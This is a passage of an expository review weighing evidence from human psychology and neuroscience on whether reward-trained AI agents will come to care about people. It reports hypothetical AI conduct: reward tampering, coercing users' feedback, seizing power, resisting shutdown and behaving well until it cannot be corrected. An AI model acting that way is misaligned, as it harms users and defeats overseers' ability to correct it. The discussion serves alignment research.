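The emphasis on context also has some support. *shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience. It finds that the theory's treatment of context resembles conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences, such as the effect of general beliefs on particular likes. Suppose Nora learns at twenty that Tom smiled at her only because he wanted to copy her homework. Her fondness for him may disappear that evening, though nothing has punished her for joking with him.

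In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx proposes an account that fits such cases better. In ordinary RL, reward is both the signal the learner learns from and the quantity it is supposed to maximise. In de Font Reaulx's account, reward is only evidence about a hidden quantity that the learner is pursuing, and other evidence can change the learner's estimate of that quantity directly. For example, someone who wants a donut wants it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even without taking a bite.

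A defender of shard theory could answer that earlier rewards built a different shard, such as a dislike of being used, and that the news about Tom activates it. This explains why Nora avoids him, but it less easily explains why she stops feeling fond of him. Proponents concede a related gap, which is that the theory has no good explanation for how people get better with age at seeing which of their past choices were mistakes, sometimes years later and without any new reward. The habit process that Collins found is another problem for the theory, because it strengthens actions whether or not a reward follows.

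The theory still has some use, since reward clearly shapes many motives in roughly the way it describes. But if beliefs and arguments can change what people care about, stories, sermons and conversations may do a lot to make people kind. A designer who copied only the rewards would then leave out part of the process that Pope wants to repeat.

### Addiction and the reward button

Addiction is the best-known case in which reward overrides everything else a person values. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that it follows from a flaw in temporal-difference learning. Normally the prediction error shrinks as a reward becomes familiar. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, and Redish supposed that no expectation could cancel this part of the signal, which he called $D$:

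$$\delta = \max\big(r + \gamma V(\text{next state}) - V(\text{state}) + D,\; D\big)$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 1 for Tom's smile, the value Nora places on seeing him climbs to 1 and stays there. If a drug gives the same reward and has a $D$ of 0.5, its value passes 1 on the eleventh dose. Every dose after that adds another 0.05, because the error can never fall below 0.5. The drug's value is about 5.5 after 100 doses and about 10.5 after 200. With enough doses, it exceeds the value of seeing Tom, or of anything else whose value is fixed.

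If cocaine always produces a positive prediction error, as the model assumes, an animal should learn about a new cue even when another cue already predicts the drug. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this on rats in 2007 and found that the existing cue blocked learning about the new one, as it does with ordinary rewards, so the strong form of the theory is probably wrong. The model also implies that the drug's learned value only ever rises, which fits poorly with how often people recover. Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam and found that only about 12% relapsed, even briefly, in the three years after they came home.

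Direct brain stimulation is closer to the button in Turner's argument. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose brain electrode, implanted for chronic pain, also gave her erotic pleasure. She eventually used the device all day, neglected her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, but soon demanded it back. She seems to have kept her other motives, but they were too weak to stop her when the reward was available.

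Most people never have such a device, so the evidence that they would refuse one comes mainly from hypothetical questions. Many say that they wouldn't plug into a machine that gave them any experience they liked. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When they were told nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay. So part of people's reluctance to plug in seems to come from attachment to the life they already have. This fits shard theory quite well, because the motives it describes concern familiar people and projects. But people might choose differently if the device were real.

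These cases suggest that Turner's claim holds for people who can see the danger before their first dose, but that learned motives protect them much less afterwards. Turner therefore recommends keeping the button away from an agent until it can understand what pressing it would do, much as parents keep cocaine away from babies.

### Caring about those who can't fight back

Nora has selfish reasons to treat Tom well, since he can retaliate or stop helping her. Critics of Turner and Pope have suggested that people are aligned mainly with others of similar power. Even the belief that everyone deserves equal treatment can serve self-interest, because anyone who is healthy today may fall ill and need that protection. An AI system that never expected to be weak would not have this reason to treat others equally.

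People behave worse when they can get away with it. In the dictator game, one person decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. In a version that John List published in 2007, about 70% of people gave something when they could only keep the money or give some away. When they could also take a dollar from the other player, about a third gave anything, and when they could take five dollars, about one in ten did. On a larger scale, people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food.

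Parents have almost complete power over their babies and mostly use it kindly. Some people give up meat for the sake of animals that will never repay them. Pope argues that this variation in how much people care is a reason for hope. Picking out the most caring person in a thousand takes only about ten bits of selection, since $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$. He thinks that if so little selection makes such a difference, the process that produces caring probably hasn't reached its limit. He draws an analogy to flight, where no bird can lift a ton but aircraft built on the same aerodynamic principles lift far more.

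Parents care for their children and vegetarians spare animals, which refutes the claim that power always destroys concern for the weak. Pope's arithmetic is less convincing, because people have to be selected by their observed behavior. If Nora ranks first among a thousand people who all live under laws and among equals, we still know little about how she would act without either. Aircraft designers understood lift and could test a wing in a wind tunnel, but we have no comparable way to test how someone would act with absolute power.

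An agent that could rewrite itself could also change its own motives. Byrnes worries that such an agent might resolve conflicts among its desires by deleting some, possibly including its concern for people, just as many people would delete their taste for junk food if they could. People with that ability would probably keep their affection for those they care about. But people have very little ability to edit their desires, so we have hardly any evidence about what they would do with more.

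### How human do safe motives have to be?

Carlsmith argues that a safe agent may not need human values, in which case how people acquire them would matter less. He accepts that an agent running the world without supervision would need almost exactly the right long-term goals, because pursuing slightly wrong ones hard enough could leave a world that people found worthless. But he thinks developers should build agents that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, for example by seizing power or resisting shutdown. Such agents mainly need a strong aversion to certain actions, and this aversion can be quite unlike a human conscience.

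His framework has four parts: how satisfied the agent is with its best permitted option ($S$), how much it wants the power that it could gain by going rogue ($A$, for ambition), how much it fears failing ($F$), and how averse it is to rogue behaviour in itself ($I$, for inhibition). In a simplified version, an agent with a probability $p$ of succeeding stays safe if

$$S > pA - (1-p)F - I$$

Suppose that $S$ is 10, $A$ is 100, $F$ is 50 and the agent has a 90% chance of success. Going rogue is then worth 85 before inhibition, so any inhibition above 75 keeps the agent safe. If the agent becomes more capable and its chance of success rises to 99%, the inhibition must be above 88.5. An inhibition of 100 is enough in both cases, and so is 1,000. The designer can therefore set the inhibition ten times higher than intended and still have a safe agent, but doesn't have that margin for error with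 long-term goals that the agent will pursue as hard as it can.

The tolerance has limits, since an agent may find a route to power that its inhibition doesn't cover, where $I$ is effectively 0. Carlsmith also concedes that strange motives make it harder for people to predict how an agent will behave in new situations. He compares such agents to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but are still reliable enough to use. Even so, he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives in systems smarter than people.

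If Carlsmith is right about the goal, the human example is less relevant than Turner and Pope suggest. Many people care about others, keep promises and refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, so they show that a learner can acquire concern for others and strong inhibitions. But as Carlsmith points out, people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, and very few would accept having their values corrected by someone else. Nora might risk her life for Tom, but she wouldn't let him rewrite her values because he thought he could improve them.

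### What one successful design can prove

People show that learning that includes reward, along with a great deal of prediction and inheritance, can produce someone who cares about others for more than the reward. One example is enough to refute the claim that this is impossible. But the evidence comes only from human brains and human childhoods, in people whose power always had limits. We have no such evidence about a much more powerful agent with a different reward function, because none has existed for us to observe.

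A forecast depends instead on how often the designs that developers are likely to try would turn out well. Suppose the figure is 80% under one theory and 1% under another. If the human design had been chosen at random, the fact that it produces caring people would favour the first theory by 80 to 1. But this design may have survived partly because it produced caring, since parents who looked after their children left more descendants, and so did people whom others trusted. If evolution was bound to continue until it produced a design of this kind, we would see caring people under either theory, and the ratio would be 1 to 1. The true ratio lies between those extremes and depends mainly on whether caring comes easily from ordinary learning or needed special rewards that took a long time to evolve.

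## How much does human morality depend on inborn social drives?

Byrnes thinks caring did need special rewards. He agrees with shard theory that people acquire motives by reinforcement, and he thinks the brain is close to a model-based RL agent. But he doesn't think a crude reward, like one for seeing a smile, could make Nora care about Tom when he isn't there.

In *Social drives 1*, an essay from 2025, Byrnes argues that a desire lasts only if it matches a lasting pattern in the reward function, because people never stop learning. Suppose Nora's liking for Tom's smile spreads to the idea of phoning him when he is ill, so that phoning starts with a value of 0.5. If only a visible smile counts as a reward, each call brings a reward of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of phoning falls to about 0.06 after twenty calls, and Nora stops calling.

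The calculation assumes an ordinary TD learner. In the habit process that Collins described, each call would make Nora more likely to phone again, whatever the result. But she could have that habit without wanting Tom to be well, and it wouldn't lead her to look for a better way to help him.

Byrnes illustrates his alternative with the fear of spiders. Genes can build a detector for a large scuttling shape, but not for a spider hidden behind the sofa. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, closing their eyes would end people's fear. It doesn't, so Byrnes concludes that the brain generalises before it computes the reward as well as afterwards, and that the thought of a nearby spider produces a real negative reward. He thinks the thought of a distant friend suffering does too.

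### A learning part and a steering part

In his preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts with random connections and builds a person's whole understanding of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that genes specify. It contains drives such as hunger and aversion to pain, so it serves as a reward function.

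This division creates a problem. Suppose Nora hears that Tom has insulted her. Her cortex represents this as a pattern of activity that grew out of her own experience, and her genes can't know in advance which pattern that will be. Yet an inborn circuit somehow has to react to it. An earlier online version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* sets out Byrnes's solution in detail:

1. Inborn detectors in the brainstem respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a signal that means roughly "I'm thinking of another person".
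2. A small learning circuit, probably in or near the amygdala, learns which thoughts tend to occur when that signal is on. After that, the thought of Tom can switch it on when he isn't in the room.
3. The steering subsystem also directs attention and controls when learning happens. When Nora notices a face, her attention jumps to it, so the circuit learns about the face and not about her daydream.
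4. For a fraction of a second, the signal also turns her attention away from the state of her own body. Any feeling that her cortex represents at that moment is therefore probably Tom's. Circuits that learned to recognise Nora's own pain can now pick up his.

This gives the steering subsystem a brief and crude reading of someone else's feelings, which it can turn into reward. Byrnes presents the next stage as a diagram, but a simple equation captures its main parts:

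$$\text{reward} = \text{friendliness} \times \text{importance} \times \text{perceived feeling}$$

Friendliness runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend. Importance depends on how strongly the other person draws Nora's attention. Suppose Tom is her friend, his importance is 0.5 and his pain registers as −0.8. Nora then gets a reward of −0.4 and wants his pain to stop. If she has come to see him as an enemy, his pain gives her a reward of +0.4 instead.

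*Social drives 1* sorts the rewards from this circuit into four kinds, according to whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about Nora:

| | Tom is thinking about something else | Tom is thinking about Nora |
|---|---|---|
| **Nora sees him as a friend** | Sympathy reward: she wants him to be happy | Approval reward: she wants him to think well of her |
| **Nora sees him as an enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: she wants him to suffer | Provocation reward: she wants to pick a fight |

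In this theory, the same circuit also produces the desire for approval. When Tom looks Nora in the eye, her detectors respond strongly, and he is almost certainly thinking about her. His pleasure or displeasure therefore affects her most when it concerns her. Byrnes suggests that much of people's respect for social norms and much of their interest in status come from this desire.

### Which parts are conjecture?

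Byrnes considers the two subsystems, the detectors, and the learning circuits well established. He feels fairly good about his account of how people briefly read others' feelings, but calls the circuit for compassion and spite much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has found the neurons that would carry the signal for another person or mark someone as a friend. Byrnes guesses that they are in the hypothalamus and suggests looking for them by tracing the connections from the brain's inborn face detector.

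Even the parts of Byrnes's account that he considers settled are open to dispute. For instance, he thinks the cortex learns all its concepts from scratch, whereas Zador thinks the inherited rules for wiring the brain contain a lot of useful structure.

Animal experiments support social drives more clearly than they support this particular circuit. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that also brought food to another rat, and freed a trapped rat only when the two were on friendly terms. In the trapped-rat study by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues, rats raised from birth among a different strain later freed strangers of that strain but not of their own. So the rats seem to have had a drive to help, while experience determined whom they helped. Byrnes accepts that a simpler mechanism could explain the helping, such as an inborn liking for the squeak of a happy rat.

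Research on babies provides weaker evidence for inborn moral preferences than it once seemed to. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape struggling up a hill, which one character pushed up and another pushed down. When offered the two characters, 26 of 28 infants reached for the helper. When 37 laboratories later repeated the experiment with more than 500 infants, only about half did. Byrnes's theory doesn't require babies to make such judgments, because it concerns how learners react to the feelings of people who matter to them.

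### Sympathy without kindness

An inborn sympathy reward would not always make people kind. If people find a friend's suffering unpleasant, they can relieve the unpleasantness by helping, but also by looking away. *Social drives 1* adds that they can decide the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant, or actually fine, or stop seeing the sufferer as a person. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to suffering than that they avoid it. Part of his explanation is that people like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

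Sympathy can also encourage meddling. If Nora wanted only for Tom to feel good, she would have a reason to slip antidepressants into his drink against his wishes. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval usually restrains such impulses. If he is right, a designer who managed to copy only the sympathy reward into an agent would leave out a motive that usually keeps people from meddling.

### The "Era of Experience" proposal

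Silver and Sutton's proposal for steering agents contains no social drive of this kind. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world, such as profit, exam results or energy use. They suggest that even one such measurement might produce broad abilities, because achieving a simple goal in a complicated world takes many skills. But they recognize that an agent pursuing a single measurement wouldn't reliably do what its user wants, so they let the user's goal determine how the agent's reward combines the measurements.

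Learning would then happen at two levels, with the user's feedback adjusting the reward function and the agent learning from that function. Nobody has to write down human values in advance, and a small amount of feedback can guide a great deal of learning. In a podcast, Silver applied this to the story of a machine that covers the world in paperclips. He said the system would change what it was optimising once the paperclips began to distress people. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

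In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes objects that an agent can push up any of these measurements in ways the user would hate. An agent rewarded for the user's steps could attach the step counter to a paint-shaking machine, and one rewarded for the user's sleep could drug the user. Feedback doesn't solve this, because a powerful agent could force the user to report being satisfied. Choosing between reward functions doesn't help either if every available choice leads to similar behavior.

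Silver and Sutton could reply that engineers deal with such problems all the time. When an agent misbehaves, they switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes agrees that this works now and expects it to keep working for a while. He thinks it will fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, perhaps by behaving well until nobody can switch it off. If he is right, developers could learn little from years of successful corrections about whether the next one will work. For the same reason, his claim is hard to test safely in advance.

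A more basic disagreement is whether an agent could come to care about people just by living among them. Byrnes gives the example of an observer without social drives who watches a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream and that Ahmed wants some, but this doesn't make the observer want Ahmed to get it. Byrnes points out that hunters use their understanding of an animal's mind to kill it. An agent might also find that cooperation benefits it in 95% of situations, but Byrnes expects a capable learner to notice the other 5% and act differently in them.

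In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes extends the argument to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks that, in practice, an AI system can achieve impressive things only by imitating skilled people or by searching for whatever actions bring about a given outcome. RL and planning algorithms do the latter, and they use any means available unless something in the reward function prevents it. A rule against lying, for example, ends up discouraging only the lies that would be caught. He grants that language models mostly aren't ruthless, because they get their abilities from imitating people who aren't.

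One reader objected that a language model might keep its human-like goals while further training makes it more capable. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years and develop new sciences and technologies. He argues that the models would need some way to select which ideas to keep, that this selection would have to depend on results, and that the influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries. The reader pointed out that human civilisation also selects ideas by their results, yet social instincts have kept people from becoming ruthless. It remains unclear whether imitation can give a model something that works like those instincts and survives later training.

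Byrnes thinks a reward function that would align RL agents probably exists, but that nobody knows what it is. On his account, the human example would apply to an agent only if the agent shared the relevant parts of our reward function as well as our way of learning. Those parts could be difficult to copy, because he thinks the human brain bases some rewards on what a person is thinking, not only on what the person does. Developers would need a reliable way to read an agent's thoughts about people and use them to set its reward.

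### Moral aversion as a stored value

Byrnes's theory is about where moral rewards come from, but psychologists have also studied what people learn from them. Most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it, although this also kills one person to save five. In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman explained the difference in terms of model-based and model-free learning. A model-based process compares the outcomes and favours saving the five. A model-free process attaches a negative value to the act of pushing, because pushing people has had bad results since early childhood.

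An experiment Cushman and colleagues published the year before fits this well. Volunteers carried out pretend acts of violence, such as firing a toy gun at the experimenter or smacking a lifelike baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do these things or made similar movements that weren't violent. They knew that nobody would get hurt, so their reaction can't have come from predicting the outcome.

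But the experiment doesn't show that the volunteers learned the aversion through reward. Few of them can have learned from experience what happens after someone smacks a baby against a table, so any learned aversion must have generalized from milder acts or from what they had seen and heard. Cushman's explanation also relies on model-free learning, and later studies of human choice have found less of it than researchers expected in 2013.

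If Cushman is right, an agent could acquire a similar aversion from negative rewards for small harms, without any concern for the people it might hurt. This could provide the strong inhibitions that Carlsmith wants. But the aversion would depend on how closely an action resembled the ones that had been penalized. Editing a file that controls a city's water supply doesn't look much like pushing someone, so an agent penalized only for pushing people might have no aversion to it.

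Cushman's theory also doesn't explain why the early experiences were unpleasant. A child who hits another child may dislike the scolding, the other child's crying, or both. A child who minds only the scolding has less reason to hold back when no adult is watching, so the theory still needs something like Byrnes's drives to explain why most people are reluctant to hurt others even in private.

### Learning to benefit someone else

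People can learn from rewards that go to others. In 2016 Patricia Lockwood and colleagues asked volunteers to choose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which paid off 75% of the time and the other 25%. The winnings went to the volunteer in some blocks of 16 trials, to a stranger in others, and to nobody in the rest. Volunteers learned to win for the stranger, though more slowly than for themselves. Brain scans showed that activity in the subgenual anterior cingulate, a region of the frontal cortex, tracked prediction errors only when the stranger stood to gain. Volunteers who scored higher on a test of empathy learned faster for the stranger.

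Jo Cutler, Lockwood and colleagues repeated the task in 2021 with 152 adults, half aged roughly 18 to 36 and the rest 60 to 80. The younger group again learned faster for themselves than for others. The older group learned more slowly for themselves than the younger group did, but just as fast for others. People who reported more callous and manipulative traits learned more slowly for others.

These studies show that someone else's gain can serve as the reward in an ordinary learning rule. They are less informative about people's motives. The volunteers may have cared about the stranger, or they may have wanted to look decent to the experimenters. People also work for points that are worth nothing, so the blocks with no recipient are an important control. A block of 16 trials with two symbols is simple enough for people to rely heavily on working memory, so a fitted learning rate may partly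 measure how hard they were concentrating.

A designer can easily build an agent that does well at this task because the stranger's gain is a number. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to measure how well a person is doing, and the agent can tamper with that measurement, as it could with the step counter.

### Damage to the frontal lobes

Studies of people with brain damage can show which regions are necessary for moral behaviour. Many focus on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area in the lower middle of the frontal lobes that helps people judge what things are worth.

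In 2024 Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues compared 25 people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 15 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy volunteers. Participants chose between resting and squeezing a handle to earn rewards, either for themselves or for someone else. People with ventromedial damage earned less for others than either comparison group did, and squeezed less hard when someone else would benefit. Within this area, damage nearer the midline reduced helping, while damage further to the side increased it. Because the study measured willingness to work, it shows that the area supports the motive to help, but not that people need the area to learn how to help.

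Cases of early brain damage are more informative about learning. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had injured their prefrontal cortex before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up in stable homes with siblings who turned out normally. As adults they lied and stole without apparent guilt, and they reasoned about moral problems at a childish level. People who suffer similar damage as adults may behave badly too, but they usually still know the rules. So the prefrontal cortex seems to help children acquire moral knowledge, which they can keep even if the area is damaged later.

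Two cases can't establish much, and these don't show whether the people lacked a social drive or had a general problem with learning. Both also kept making risky choices in a gambling game, where nobody else's feelings were involved. They may have failed to learn morality from ordinary scolding for the same reason they didn't learn caution from losing money.

Brain damage in adulthood can also change moral judgement. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that six people with ventromedial damage were unusually willing to approve of acts like pushing the man off the footbridge. Cushman's theory would predict this if the damage had weakened their stored aversion to pushing, but a loss of sympathy for the man would also explain it, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two.

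### What is missing in psychopathy?

Psychopathy seems like a natural test of Byrnes's theory, but a missing social drive isn't the only possible explanation for it. People with psychopathy lack guilt and concern for others, although many grow up with ordinary rewards and punishments. That would be hard to explain if a normal learning rule and a normal childhood were enough to make someone care. However, decades of research have also found differences in how they learn, so their learning rule may not be normal.

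In 1957 the psychologist David Lykken had prisoners learn a sequence of lever presses in which some wrong levers gave an electric shock. Psychopathic participants learned the correct sequence about as well as others but were worse at avoiding the shocks. In 1970 Frank Schmauk varied the punishment. Psychopathic participants again did poorly when a mistake brought a shock or a verbal rebuke, but they learned as well as others when it cost them money. Their performance therefore depended on whether they minded the punishment, not on a general inability to learn from it.

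Other results suggest that attention matters. In 1987 Joseph Newman and colleagues gave prisoners a card game in which the chance of losing rose from 10% in the first ten cards to 100% in the last ten. If wins and losses were the same size, someone who stopped after fifty cards would finish about 20 wins ahead on average, while someone who played all hundred would finish 10 behind. Psychopathic prisoners kept playing too long compared with other prisoners, even though they were losing money. When the researchers displayed the earlier results and made everyone wait five seconds before the next card, the difference disappeared. Psychopathic prisoners could evidently learn from losses when they had to pause and could see their earlier results.

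Something similar may be true of empathy. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues showed films of hands touching or hurting one another to 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men. When the men just watched, the offenders' brains responded less than the other men's in regions that are also active when people have such experiences themselves. When the researchers asked the men to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference shrank considerably. So the offenders could simulate other people's feelings but didn't do it spontaneously.

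Byrnes's sketch could accommodate much of this, because in it the response to other people depends on arousal and involuntary attention. Someone who rarely becomes aroused might react weakly both to threats and to another person's distress. But the sketch is hard to refute with this kind of evidence, because a weak response could be attributed to the detectors, the attention or the friendliness signal. Psychopathy seems to involve both a weak spontaneous response to others and trouble using feedback, and nobody has shown that one causes the other.

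The evidence counts against explaining psychopathy as ignorance of moral rules. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl asked 109 prison inmates which acts on a list would be wrong even if there were no rule against them. Inmates with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse. People can apparently know moral rules quite well without much desire to follow them.

Social training without the usual motives can even backfire. In 1992 Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier followed up men from an intensive therapy programme in a Canadian secure hospital, where patients spent much of their time discussing one another's feelings:

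| Convicted or charged again for violence | Went through the programme | Matched men who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic offenders | 77% | 55% |
| Other offenders | 22% | 39% |

Byrnes quotes Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, which compares one man's talks about empathy to a finishing school for faking it. The programme was unusual in using compulsory treatment and drugs such as LSD, and the men were not randomly assigned, so the figures don't show that all therapy would have this effect. They do suggest that the same social training can have opposite results in people who start with different motives, which counts against the hope that a human upbringing would make an agent care about others.

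Upbringing still matters for children with an inherited risk of callousness. Essi Viding and colleagues estimated from a large study of British twins that genes account for about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous seven-year-olds and other children. In a study of 561 adoptive families, Luke Hyde, Rebecca Waller and colleagues found that children whose biological mothers had been antisocial tended to be more callous. The link was much weaker when the adoptive mother often praised and encouraged the child. An inborn social drive may therefore be weak rather than absent, and warm parenting may strengthen it or make up for it.

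### Rules inferred from a few examples

The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks children learn many moral rules by statistical inference and rely much less on reward. Most people judge it worse to harm someone than to allow the same harm to happen. Few parents explain this distinction, which some researchers have taken as evidence that it is inborn. Nichols and his colleagues argued in 2016 that children could infer it from the examples they hear.

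Suppose a child is trying to work out whether a rule forbids only doing something or also allowing it. The narrow rule covers 10 kinds of behaviour, and the broad one covers those 10 and 10 more. If adults pick their examples at random from what the rule forbids, each example of *doing* has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one. After three such examples and none of allowing, the odds in favour of the narrow rule are

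$$\frac{(1/10)^3}{(1/20)^3} = 8$$

A child who started out undecided would now be about 89% sure of the narrow rule, because if the rule were broad, some of the examples would probably have been about allowing. When Nichols and colleagues taught adults unfamiliar rules through a few examples, the adults generalised in roughly this way.

Young children also infer rules readily. Marco Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2016 that three-year-olds who had seen an adult do something once, with no sign that it was a rule, protested when someone else did it differently. A learner that needed a reward or punishment for each rule couldn't learn this fast.

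To share this ability, an artificial agent would need only examples, sensible assumptions about how people choose them, and a set of possible rules that includes the right one. Language models are trained on human text, which contains plenty of examples. But a learner only finds out what the rule is through inference. Nichols himself argued in an earlier book, *Sentimental Rules*, that ordinary moral judgement depends on emotional responses to suffering as well as on a body of rules. The prison inmates who recognised moral wrongs show that people can know the rules without the usual emotional responses.

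### Values learned from a society

Children's sense of fairness depends partly on where they grow up. In a 2015 study, Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues offered sweets to 866 pairs of children in seven countries. One child in each pair could accept the proposed division or reject it, leaving both with nothing. By middle childhood, children in all seven countries would reject a division that gave them less than the other child. Older children would also reject a division that gave them more, but only in Canada, the United States and Uganda. Resentment at getting less may come fairly directly from inborn drives, while the willingness to give up an unfair advantage seems to develop only in certain kinds of society.

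In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask whether an artificial agent could learn its conduct from a society in this way. In their mathematical model, every copy of an agent faces the same choice between completing a task and following a rule. Copies that take the action people reward on that occasion multiply, and the rest disappear. Suppose people reward completing the task 80% of the time. A population that always completes the task dies out the first time people reward following the rule instead. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$).

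An agent doesn't know these percentages in advance, so it has to learn them. The model's learner counts how often people have rewarded the task in each kind of situation. If it has met a situation $n$ times and people rewarded the task $k$ times, then, starting from no preference, it completes the task with probability

$$\frac{1 + k}{2 + n}$$

The learner's choices don't depend on how valuable the task is, so increasing that value can't make it break a rule. An agent that simply adds up fixed weights for the task and the rule will break the rule if the task is valuable enough.

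The learner does change when its rewards change. Good conduct that took a long time to learn is slow to reverse, but occasional violations begin much sooner. Suppose people have rewarded the learner 100 times for observing a rule, and it then moves to a training environment that rewards only completing the task. It takes 100 of the new rewards before the learner breaks the rule at least half the time. But if someone checks one decision at each step, they will more likely than not have seen a violation after 12 new rewards. If the learner had been rewarded 1,000 times for observing the rule, the first figure would be 1,000 and the second 37.

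Small neural networks kept to learned rules much better when they continued training on their past experience. One network learned to predict which action people would reward and kept practising on its whole history. After about 21 task-only lessons in each situation, it broke the rules 12% of the time. Similar networks that trained only on their latest experience broke them more than 97% of the time after three or four lessons. A network trained by reward that replayed its whole history followed the rules throughout, while one without replay abandoned them completely within about ten lessons.

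Brennan and colleagues tested no language models, and they say their model leaves out agents that manipulate the people judging them. The model also doesn't describe how children acquire values. The learner reproduces whatever its society rewards, good or bad, and nothing in the model corresponds to caring about anyone. People could rely on such an agent only if its surroundings kept rewarding good conduct or its training preserved what it had learned.

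If Byrnes is right that children have an inborn drive for approval, a frown is itself a punishment, and so is the thought of one. A child who has learned what her parents would think could then keep feeling their disapproval even where nobody objects to what she does. A trial-and-error agent without that drive has only what it learned from past rewards to counteract the new rewards it gets there.

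## How have AI systems trained by reward behaved so far?

Developers have trained agents by reward for years, and their behaviour is more direct evidence than anything about children. Anyone who draws conclusions about an artificial agent from Nora has to assume that differences in brains, rewards and upbringing don't matter much, but observing the agent itself makes that assumption unnecessary. Researchers can also train the same agent twice and change only the reward, which nobody can do with a child.

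Artificial agents also avoid part of the selection problem in the human evidence, because an agent built for a purpose other than caring has no history of selection for it, unlike people. Suppose again that developers' designs turn out well 80% of the time under one theory and 1% of the time under another. An agent that turns out well favours the first theory by as much as 80 to 1, and one that turns out badly favours the second by about 5 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.20). In practice both ratios are smaller, because the designs resemble one another and developers retrain or drop models that misbehave. Controlled experiments are therefore more informative than the good behaviour of a released product.

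Byrnes expects reward-trained agents to be manageable as long as people can correct them, so good behaviour under those conditions does little to favour his opponents' view over his. Bad behaviour is more informative, at least about whether ordinary methods produce aligned agents by default.

### Goals learned in a maze

The cleanest experiments use agents with no pretraining. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small neural networks to find an object in a maze. An agent received 1 point for reaching its goal, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on a single goal for 3 million steps. Another 96 then trained for 3 million more on a second goal, which sometimes shared a colour or shape with the first.

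The researchers next put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first in 100 runs. They used 276 pairs of objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. These 108 agents had trained only in mazes with one object, so they had not been trained to choose between two. They could have wandered about or chosen inconsistently.

To test whether each agent's preferences were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for that agent and assumed that the agent chose between objects by the softmax rule, with a β of 1. If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores fits an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When the researchers fitted scores to three-quarters of the pairs, the scores predicted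 the agent's favourite in almost 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure is for a larger set of 298 agents, including some trained with a worthless second object in the maze. So the agents had fairly coherent preferences about choices they had never faced.

Goals from the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, and it liked crosses too. The result was different when the two objects shared a feature. An agent trained on a red object and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

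Brown and Young explain this with a model partly inspired by Rescorla's work on animal learning. In a simplified form, the value of an object is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training raises both by equal amounts until the total reaches a target. With a target of 2 and all values starting at 0, the model gives:

| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
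| Red cross only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, red is already worth 1 when the second stage starts, so only 1 point of value remains to be learned, and the two features split it. This closely resembles the blocking that Kamin found in rats. The full model also lets some features count for more than others. Crosses influenced agents' preferences most, and black, the colour of the maze walls, influenced them least.

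A version of the model that considered only the last stage of training predicted the agents' preferences clearly worse than the full model. A version that included both stages but ignored their order did almost as well. So the agents' earlier training mattered a good deal, but the order of the stages usually mattered less.

These results support shard theory's claim that rewards leave behind motives which later training doesn't automatically remove. Developers therefore have some reason to expect a good motive instilled early to last, but also a bad one instilled by accident. The agents also show how easily such an accident can happen. An agent earns the same reward for reaching a red cross whether it is seeking red things or crosses, just as a child whose friend always sits by the window could end up seeking windows.

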